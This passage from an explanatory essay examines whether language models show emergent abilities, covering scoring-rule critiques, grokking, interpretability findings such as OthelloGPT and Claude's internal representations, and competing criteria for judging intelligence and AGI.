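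Another case shows why emergence appeals to people who believe in scaling. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had suggested, once it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

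However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also listed dozens of tasks on which no model had yet beaten chance, and warned that some abilities might never emerge.

### The scoring-rule objection

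Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

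For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of getting each token right | Answers with all ten right | Average number of tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 9 |
| 0.97 | 74% | 9.7 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than three percentage points to the score, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.97 adds 39 points. In the middle column, an ability seems to appear from almost nothing, but the right-hand column shows the same models improving steadily.

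The formula also makes the GPT-3 result look less abrupt. If each sum has three digits and errors are independent, 80% accuracy requires about 93% accuracy on each digit, 8% requires 43%, and 1% requires 22%. Accuracy per digit would then have risen from at most 22% to 93% as the model grew about thirtyfold. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller models were already above the 10% expected from choosing digits at random.

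Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the scores improved gradually instead of jumping. They also used more test questions, because a test with a hundred questions usually cannot distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly. The other gives a point only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, so a model that gives the right option 30% and a wrong one 35% scores zero.

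Researchers have also made abilities appear to emerge on purpose. Small networks improved smoothly with size at recognising handwritten characters, but they appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted a success only if a network classified several images in a row correctly.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since revised to include work from 2026), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that partial credit can be misleading. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Someone who needs correct sums also benefits a great deal when accuracy rises from 8% to 80%, even if accuracy per digit improved smoothly.

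This reply supports the claim that the jumps matter, but not the claim that they are unpredictable. If accuracy per token follows a steady trend, a developer can estimate when whole answers will start to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models never have any. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring without partial credit could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

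### Jumps that remain under other scoring rules

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On eight tests, performance improved steadily from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold was about the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

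For the exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, but it also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The multiple-choice format was probably not the cause, since scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning. They therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. This explains why the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on more text, could outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam. However, the threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training data and their way of dividing text into tokens. One of their continuous measures also improved somewhat before the threshold, although they argue that this need not mean the models were getting better at the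 task.

Other examples are weaker. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation, as measured by BLEU, which compares short sequences of words with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU can change sharply when a model's error rate changes only a little.

Chance during training is another possible explanation for emergence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine details such as a network's starting weights. Berti and colleagues report that the study trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on tasks such as counting and addition. At some sizes, most runs either learned the task or failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size.

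If 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like a sudden jump. The split between successful and failed runs also appeared under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Companies usually cannot afford to train their largest models hundreds of times, so when one gains an ability, they may not be able to tell how much was due to its size and how much to luck.

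Berti and colleagues describe two more studies from 2025. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, learning began abruptly, and the change also appeared in the loss. Sun and Wang, by contrast, analysed more than 5,700 published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. The results are compatible because combining models from many developers can smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different families.

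Some researchers accept the improvements but explain them in more ordinary terms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews work by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attributed supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in a prompt. Without such examples, the models they tested did only slightly better than chance on almost all of 22 tasks. Those models are now old, and recent ones can do many difficult tasks without examples. The explanation also does not show why larger models became better at using examples.

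As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring rules exaggerated how suddenly many of the original examples appeared, but that some abilities do appear abruptly, at least in controlled experiments. Whether there is a known path to superintelligence depends more on whether developers can predict new abilities than on how fast those abilities appear. A developer can reasonably hope that the next model will gain an ability that present models lack, but no general method predicts which one.

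### "More is different"

The older sense of emergence owes much to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, which Wei and colleagues also cite. Anderson argued that people cannot understand large collections of particles simply by extrapolating from the behaviour of a few, because new properties appear at each level of complexity and scientists need new concepts and laws to describe them. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, connects this essay to the definition that AI researchers use. But a sudden rise in a test score is only a small part of what Anderson meant.

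In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) develop Anderson's idea. On their account, a system has an emergent property when a new and simpler description can predict its behaviour without most of the system's details. They call the step from the detailed description to the simpler one coarse-graining.

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each one. But we can predict that slowly halving the volume at constant temperature will double the pressure, without knowing where any molecule is. Volume, temperature and pressure "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once these quantities are known, more detail adds almost nothing to the prediction. Engineers can therefore design an engine without tracking its atoms.

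The relationship between pressure and volume is emergent even though both change smoothly, so emergence does not require a sudden jump. A jump is not enough for emergence either. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing line, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but the added line gives us no new, simpler way to describe the program.

As some neural networks grow, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence, because simple statistical methods such as fitting a line to data can produce it too. They are more impressed by work in progress by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of an image-recognition network's weights changed form where the error peaked. The change in performance therefore coincided with a change in how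 the network was organised.

### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation calls for a new description.
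3. Compression: the system forms a shorter internal representation of its data and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many things, much as a screen can mix a huge range of colours from red, green and blue.
5. Generalisation: abilities that the system gained from one task also help it with different tasks.

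For language models, these conditions require researchers, at a minimum, to identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict the ability. They don't specify how simple the description has to be, so borderline cases will be hard to settle. But they at least direct researchers to the network's internals, whereas the dispute over scoring concerns only its outputs.

They also distinguish two origins of complex structure. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. For example, certain crystals generate a voltage when squeezed because of how their atoms are arranged, though nobody designed them to. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a rich environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each of a language model's weights individually, using text in which people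 have recorded a vast number of facts and methods.

A network might answer physics questions because it has formed a few general concepts, or because it has absorbed an enormous number of separate patterns from physics texts. At the extreme, a network that stored every detail of its data separately would need no coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues therefore think that success on tests cannot establish emergence in a trained system.

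An ability produced by training can still be emergent. Some of their wording suggests that training itself counts against emergence, because an ability "programmed" into a network did not arise by itself. But their own examples of knowledge-in emergence include cells in the visual system that respond to contrast between the centre of a small area and its surroundings, a structure produced by evolution or learning. A better test is whether a system turned what it absorbed into something simpler.

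Better measurements of outputs cannot fully settle whether large models show emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is stronger evidence of reorganisation than a jump in one all-or-nothing score, but it doesn't identify the new organisation or show that it causes the model's abilities. To find that out, researchers have to examine and change the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

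### A board inside a network

The best-known attempt concerns Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained a smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from OthelloGPT's activations. The probe was correct about 98% of the time, compared with roughly 74% when it used the activations of an untrained network.

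This result alone shows only a correlation, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe indicated a different board. OthelloGPT then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that position. This is evidence that the model uses its information about the board to predict moves. Krakauer and colleagues consider the causal evidence weak. Such an intervention might also change other information in the network, but an accidental side effect would be unlikely to produce the right moves for so many different boards.

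The representation is also a coarse-graining of the game's history, because different sequences of moves can reach the same position. From then on, the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is.

However, OthelloGPT may not work out the board in a simple way. A 2024 analysis described its method as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. One such rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would instead use one rule for every square and direction. If the analysis is right, OthelloGPT represents the board compactly but lacks a compact method for updating it, so it only partly meets the compression condition.

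A network can also perform well with an incoherent internal map. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of streets, one model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. A model with a coherent map could have found other routes much more easily. This supports the view of Krakauer and colleagues that good performance on familiar tasks is not enough.

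### A network that learns modular addition

The clearest example of a compact mechanism comes from a simple task, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions after being trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

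At first the network memorised the training sums and did badly on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training on the same sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network computed its answers. It represented each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. On an ordinary clock, nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of two. The network did something similar with sines and cosines, then gave the highest score to the answer whose angle matched the total. With 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart and are easy to confuse. The network therefore used five clocks at once, with hands that moved at different rates, so two answers that were close together on one clock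 were usually far apart on another.

The researchers confirmed that this mechanism caused the correct answers. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five main frequencies from the network's calculations, and improved slightly when they removed the others. A few angles, rather than all the network's weights, are therefore enough to predict what it will do and to explain its success on sums it had never seen. The network clearly meets the conditions of compression and novel bases. It meets the generalisation condition at most in part, because it generalises to new sums but not to new tasks.

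It also illustrates why suddenness is a poor guide. The compact mechanism was forming gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy rose sharply only as the network lost the memorised answers that had interfered with the mechanism, so someone watching only the test score would have dated the mechanism's formation too late.

The training data contained sums but no trigonometry, so the network did not copy this method from a human explanation. But researchers could understand the method fully because the network was tiny and the task had an exact mathematical structure. That same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks could learn a different method for the same task, which confirms that we cannot tell from correct answers which method a network used.

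### Shared concepts in large language models

Researchers have begun to find causal mechanisms in large models too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This showed that the representation of the state helped cause the answer, and that the rest of the mechanism could work with a different state.

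One step in an answer may have a compact description even though the model that produces it is extremely complicated. Krakauer and colleagues quote the same study's conclusion that a faithful account of the model's mechanisms seemed to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

In a more ambitious study published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that Claude has a shared set of internal representations that many processes can use. The idea comes from a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic, but a small amount of information enters a "global workspace" where it is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this by contrasting planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, with adjusting their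 posture, which they usually do without noticing.

The researchers found these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures the effect of internal activations on later outputs, averaged across many contexts. It can therefore identify a concept that the model is ready to output before the concept appears in the text. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space.

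This method measures causal influence from the start, whereas a probe only finds information that is present. The researchers also tested the J-space by changing it. Once the concept of France was active there, Claude could use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more demanding cognitive functions. This suggests that the J-space is necessary for some kinds of reasoning but not for fluent language or simple recall.

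The most interesting result for the five conditions is that the model reuses one concept in several tasks. This is evidence of a shared building block and of a limited form of generalisation, which also bears on the stricter idea of emergent intelligence. But the researchers looked specifically for representations linked to words, so they could have missed important concepts that the model cannot easily express. Averaging across many contexts can also hide an effect that occurs in only a few.

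Anthropic invited comments on the study from several experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their criticism is useful, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

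Even if other groups confirm the results, this would show that the J-space helps cause Claude's reasoning, but not that the rest of the network adds no further information about that reasoning once the contents of the J-space are known. To test that, researchers could try to predict Claude's answers to new kinds of problem from the contents of the J-space alone. If those predictions were nearly as good as ones based on all the network's activations, a large language model would have a compact description in Anderson's sense, at least for that part of its behaviour.

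## What distinguishes intelligence from a collection of skills

A person who plays chess very well is almost certainly intelligent, but a chess program need not be. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) traces the difference to how each acquired the skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have worked for many other subjects. A program may have got its skill from its programmers, or from far more practice than any person could have, so we can infer little from its chess about what else it could learn.

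Researchers therefore need other evidence of intelligence in machines. They have proposed four main criteria:

- Breadth: the system does well at most kinds of cognitive task.
- Learning efficiency: it acquires new skills from little prior knowledge and experience.
- Economy of concepts: it solves many different problems with a few reusable ideas.
- Internal process: it produces its answers in the right kind of way.

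A system can meet one of these and fail another.

### Breadth

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turn breadth into a score out of 100. They take ten broad abilities from research on human intelligence tests and give each ten points. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. Two OpenAI models got these scores:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
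| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts hold it back. But they add up the scores for ten abilities, so a system with full marks in nine and nothing in the tenth would still get 90 out of 100. GPT-5 got 57, but it would have got zero if they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, because it scored zero in at least one ability. Both methods require full marks in every ability for a total of 100, but lower totals depend on the method, so a score of 57 does not show that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI.

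A score of zero for storing memories is also hard to interpret. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events. He kept most of what he had learned earlier, much as a language model keeps what it learned in training. In 1955 he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. The memory loss left him unable to live independently, but few people would conclude that he had stopped being intelligent.

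To show that a system is an AGI by this standard, testers would need it to score full marks in all ten abilities. They could write new questions, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. How the system produces its answers doesn't matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. In August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the newest models.

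### Efficiency in learning

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like on a known task, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough stored situations it could beat any human player, but it would be no better at handling anything unfamiliar than when it started.

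He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\,\frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

The average covers all tasks $T$ in some chosen range. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on solving it. $C$ is a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The other three quantities depend on the task, and $G$ and $E$ also depend on the practice:

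- $G$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution that the system cannot get from its starting knowledge and the simplest rule that works in practice.
- $P$, the priors, is the share of a good solution that the system has before it starts.
- $E$, the experience, is the relevant new information it receives during practice, on the same scale. If a slow learner needs the same information several times, each time counts, so $E$ can exceed 1.

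Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with $G$ = 0.5, and both start with $P$ = 0.1. The fast learner needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner needs 2.4, so its ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2. By this measure the first is five times as intelligent on that task, although an examiner who saw only the final performance could not tell them apart. If $G$ is zero, the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does it.

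The best evidence for intelligence in this sense would be high skill on tasks that were new to both the system and its developers, after no more relevant information than a person needs. Chollet built his ARC puzzles for this purpose. Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because, like the Legg-Hutter score, it measures information by the length of the shortest possible program. Language models are especially hard to assess because their score can change depending on whether pretraining counts as priors or experience. The formula limits priors to a maximum of 1 but sets no such limit on experience, and treating pretraining as part of the starting system can also lower $G$. Researchers would also have to know how much of a model's training text was relevant to a supposedly new task.

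Some researchers want this criterion to replace breadth. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general "in any meaningful way" and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Molaison's case could support that doubt, since he learned almost no new facts. Chollet could answer that Molaison still worked out new problems on the spot, which is a brief form of learning. Chollet himself claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

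### Economy of concepts

Krakauer and colleagues, who proposed the five conditions for emergence, argue that a system can have emergent abilities without being intelligent. They describe emergent intelligence as the use of compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, and call this doing "more with less".

Their main example is the inverse square law. Light from a lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance, a patch of the same size receives a quarter as much light. The same rule describes gravity, electric forces and the loudness of sound in open air. A physicist who understands it in one case can apply it to another with only a small change.

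A calculator also contains compact methods, but it cannot connect them or adapt them to a new purpose. This is why Krakauer and colleagues think a mathematician is more than a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators". They also emphasise how easily people can pass concepts on. In one line of experiments, monkeys needed long trial and error to learn the hidden structure of a task. People could learn it in minutes from spoken instructions, and their brains formed a similar pattern of activity.

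Evidence for this criterion has to come partly from inside the system. Researchers would need to find a small set of concepts, show that these concepts help the system solve very different problems, and show that it can adapt them with little extra training. Anthropic's finding that Claude reuses one representation of France in several tasks is a modest step toward such evidence.

Economy and efficient learning usually go together, but Chollet gives an example where they conflict. A program learns that a point at −0.75 is "false" and a point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which would classify −0.1 as "false". If the correct answer is "true", a program that remembers both points and copies the nearest one does better, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. A compact rule can leave out information that matters later. Krakauer and colleagues can accept this,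 since they value concepts that work on many problems, and the rule in the example fails on the next one.

### Whether people meet this standard

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that human intelligence mostly does "more with more". Experts succeed because they have learned a huge number of specific patterns, and they often do badly when the situation changes. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should count in machines too.

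His best-known evidence comes from a 1980 study of analogy by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants first read about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups down several roads at once. Participants then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when a ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is similar to the general's, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

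In one experiment, the story was part of a memory task, and nobody told participants that it might help them solve the problem. Only 3 of 15 found the solution, and perhaps only one of them recognised the analogy unprompted. In another experiment, also without a hint, 35% to 43% succeeded. When the researchers told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment and 76% gave complete or partial solutions in another.

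Kilov adds many examples involving experts. Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices with a new tax law.

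These results are good evidence that people seldom transfer ideas between subjects without help. But the experiments with hints show that many people could use the general's idea once they knew it was relevant, so their difficulty was noticing the connection. The 20% and the 76% come from different experiments, and the second figure includes partial solutions, so the gap doesn't measure the hint's effect exactly. Using an analogy can also be difficult. Kilov reports a study of mathematical analogies in which only 50% to 68% of people succeeded even after the researchers told them which numbers matched.

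Kilov accepts that some transfer is real, including the scientific use of the inverse square law. He suggests that scientists who make several such discoveries may just be lucky, like the few people in a large crowd who flip mostly heads. (If ten thousand people each flip a coin twenty times, about 200 will get fifteen or more heads; Kilov says about ten.) Luck might explain who finds a unifying idea, but it doesn't explain how thousands of students can then learn it and apply it to new problems.

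The objection refutes the claim that every intelligent act must rely on compact, general concepts. The criterion can still serve as a test of what a mind can do, because people can meet it even if they rarely do. The same allowance must then apply to machines. A language model that transfers ideas only occasionally, or only after a hint, would be no worse in that respect than most of Gick and Holyoak's participants.

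Kilov proposes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no shared principles, would be a general intelligence. It might be extremely capable, but it would have no way to handle a problem that fell outside every module, whereas the accountants in his example could learn the new tax law. If engineers had to build each new module, the system would depend on their ability to learn, and Chollet would attribute the intelligence to them.

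### Internal process

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation without any intelligence. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges that it is human, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

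Nobody could build this machine, because if the judge makes 100 remarks and has only ten sensible choices each time, there are $10^{100}$ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Block needed it to be possible only in principle, because he wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

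But no real system has room for such a table, so one that handles long, unpredictable conversations must work out many of its answers from something more compact. Good behaviour is therefore evidence about the process inside, though not conclusive evidence. A short test with familiar questions provides much weaker evidence, because a real system could have stored those answers.

People who use this criterion want a causal explanation of how a system reaches its answers. They can use Block's example to exclude one process, but not to determine which other processes are good enough.

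### Five hard cases

The criteria are easier to compare when applied to the same examples, as in the table. The last example is an AI model that proves new theorems but needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive.

| Case | Breadth | Learning efficiency | Economy of concepts | Internal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Fails | Fails; it learns nothing | Fails; it cannot adapt its methods | Not a lookup table, but very simple |
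| AlphaZero | Fails; it plays three board games | Low; it needed 44 million practice games for chess | Some within a game, none between games | Passes; it evaluates positions it has never met |
| Block's machine | Passes any typed test that fits into an hour | Fails; its builders stored everything in advance | Fails; it has a separate entry for every conversation | Fails |
| Narrow human expert | Passes outside the specialty too, though perhaps not with full marks | Passes | Passes some of the time | Passes |
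| Theorem prover that learns to drive slowly | Driving itself is not in the test | Low for driving, uncertain for mathematics | Unknown until researchers look inside | Probably passes |

Most people would agree that the human expert is intelligent and that the calculator and Block's machine are not. Block's machine would wrongly count as intelligent if breadth were the criterion. A ban on lookup tables alone would not exclude the calculator. Learning efficiency classifies all three correctly, which is the best argument for it, although it is one of the hardest criteria to measure. Economy of concepts also classifies them correctly, provided that people need to meet it only some of the time.

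Kilov's evidence is about the limits of expertise, so it doesn't show that a whole person is a collection of separate skills. A surgeon whose skill doesn't carry over to a slightly different operation can still cook dinner, argue with a builder and learn Spanish.

AlphaZero is a harder case. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its chess network contained information about many concepts that human players use, such as threats to the king. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned in chess could help it play Go. It also needed roughly 200 times as many chess games as a person would play at ten a day for sixty years, which is about 219,000.

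The theorem prover is the closest to present AI, and the criteria give the most conflicting results for it. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills, so slow progress at driving doesn't by itself lower the model's score. But driving depends mostly on seeing and predicting, and weakness in those would lower its score elsewhere. Chollet's formula counts the teenager's sixteen years of watching objects move as well as the driving lessons, and it also counts any videos in the model's training data. If the model still needs much more information in total than the teenager, it is less intelligent at learning to drive by this measure. Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so this would lower the model's score but wouldn't show that it has no intelligence.

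### The objection that there is no single scale

Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a similar point about AI from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

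A single scale of intelligence makes some sense for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely ignored this research. Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, but even a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus. The scale works for humans because they have similar bodies and brains, so we can't assume it also works for machines.

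However, we can sometimes tell that a system is ahead of people without a single scale. Suppose a person scores 60, 70 and 50 on three abilities. A system that scores 90, 95 and 80 is better at all of them, so it is ahead however the abilities are weighted. A system that scores 99, 99 and 20 is ahead only if the third ability doesn't have too much weight. Similarly, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so it was the more capable model by that test even if the totals mean little.

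Good's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in every intellectual activity, so the objection doesn't affect it. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" requires someone to decide which exceptions are acceptable and how to count domains, since chess could count as one domain or each opening could count separately. The objection is more serious for claims that one machine is twice as intelligent as another, and for the picture of an intelligence explosion as a rise in a single quantity. Forecasters should say which abilities they expect to improve.

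Kelly also makes a stronger claim, that no single AI will do everything better than we do. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. His claim is a prediction about engineering, and we can't settle it by deciding whether intelligence has a single scale. The comparison with physical machines is also too favourable to his claim, because one computer can run a chess program and a translation program side by side, whereas a crane can't also do the work of a scalpel.

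### The claim that AGI is already here

Four academics at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models are already AGI. Johnson, who described their argument for the university, reports that they compare the models with individual people. They don't require a machine to be perfect or able to do everything, because no person is either. They also don't require a body, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people also have false memories and biases.

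Chen and colleagues then consider evidence at three levels. The lowest requires adequate conversation. In a March 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they recognised the actual humans as human. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is more than we ask of most people.

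This argument is about breadth, and its best point is that critics often demand more of machines than of any individual. But *A Definition of AGI* also compares systems with an individual, a well-educated adult, and GPT-5 fell far short. The two conclusions differ partly over whether the ability to keep learning is essential. Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, says that using current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Molaison's case suggests that someone can be intelligent without this ability. But a system that lacks it cannot do many of the things people ordinarily do with their intelligence, such as becoming good at a job over several years.

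Chollet's point about chess also applies to the expert level. A gold medal is strong evidence of a teenager's general ability because of how teenagers learn mathematics. It is weaker evidence of what a model trained on a vast number of mathematical problems can do in subjects that its training didn't cover.

Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. He and two colleagues replied in *Nature*, and a longer version of that reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accepts that models are fluent in many fields and have solved some open mathematical problems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what those achievements show. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he has endorsed a test that a future model could pass.

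Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, judges intelligence by the internal process instead. He argues that we know how language models work, because people built them to predict tokens, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without intelligence. He would accept a system as AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. This standard is impossible to meet, because any machine follows some mechanism, and each advance in explaining it would count against the machine's intelligence. By the same reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would show that people are not intelligent either. "Token prediction" also describes what developers train a model to do but doesn't specify how the model does it. The small networks trained on modular addition, for example, learned different methods for the same task.

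## When a higher benchmark score shows greater intelligence

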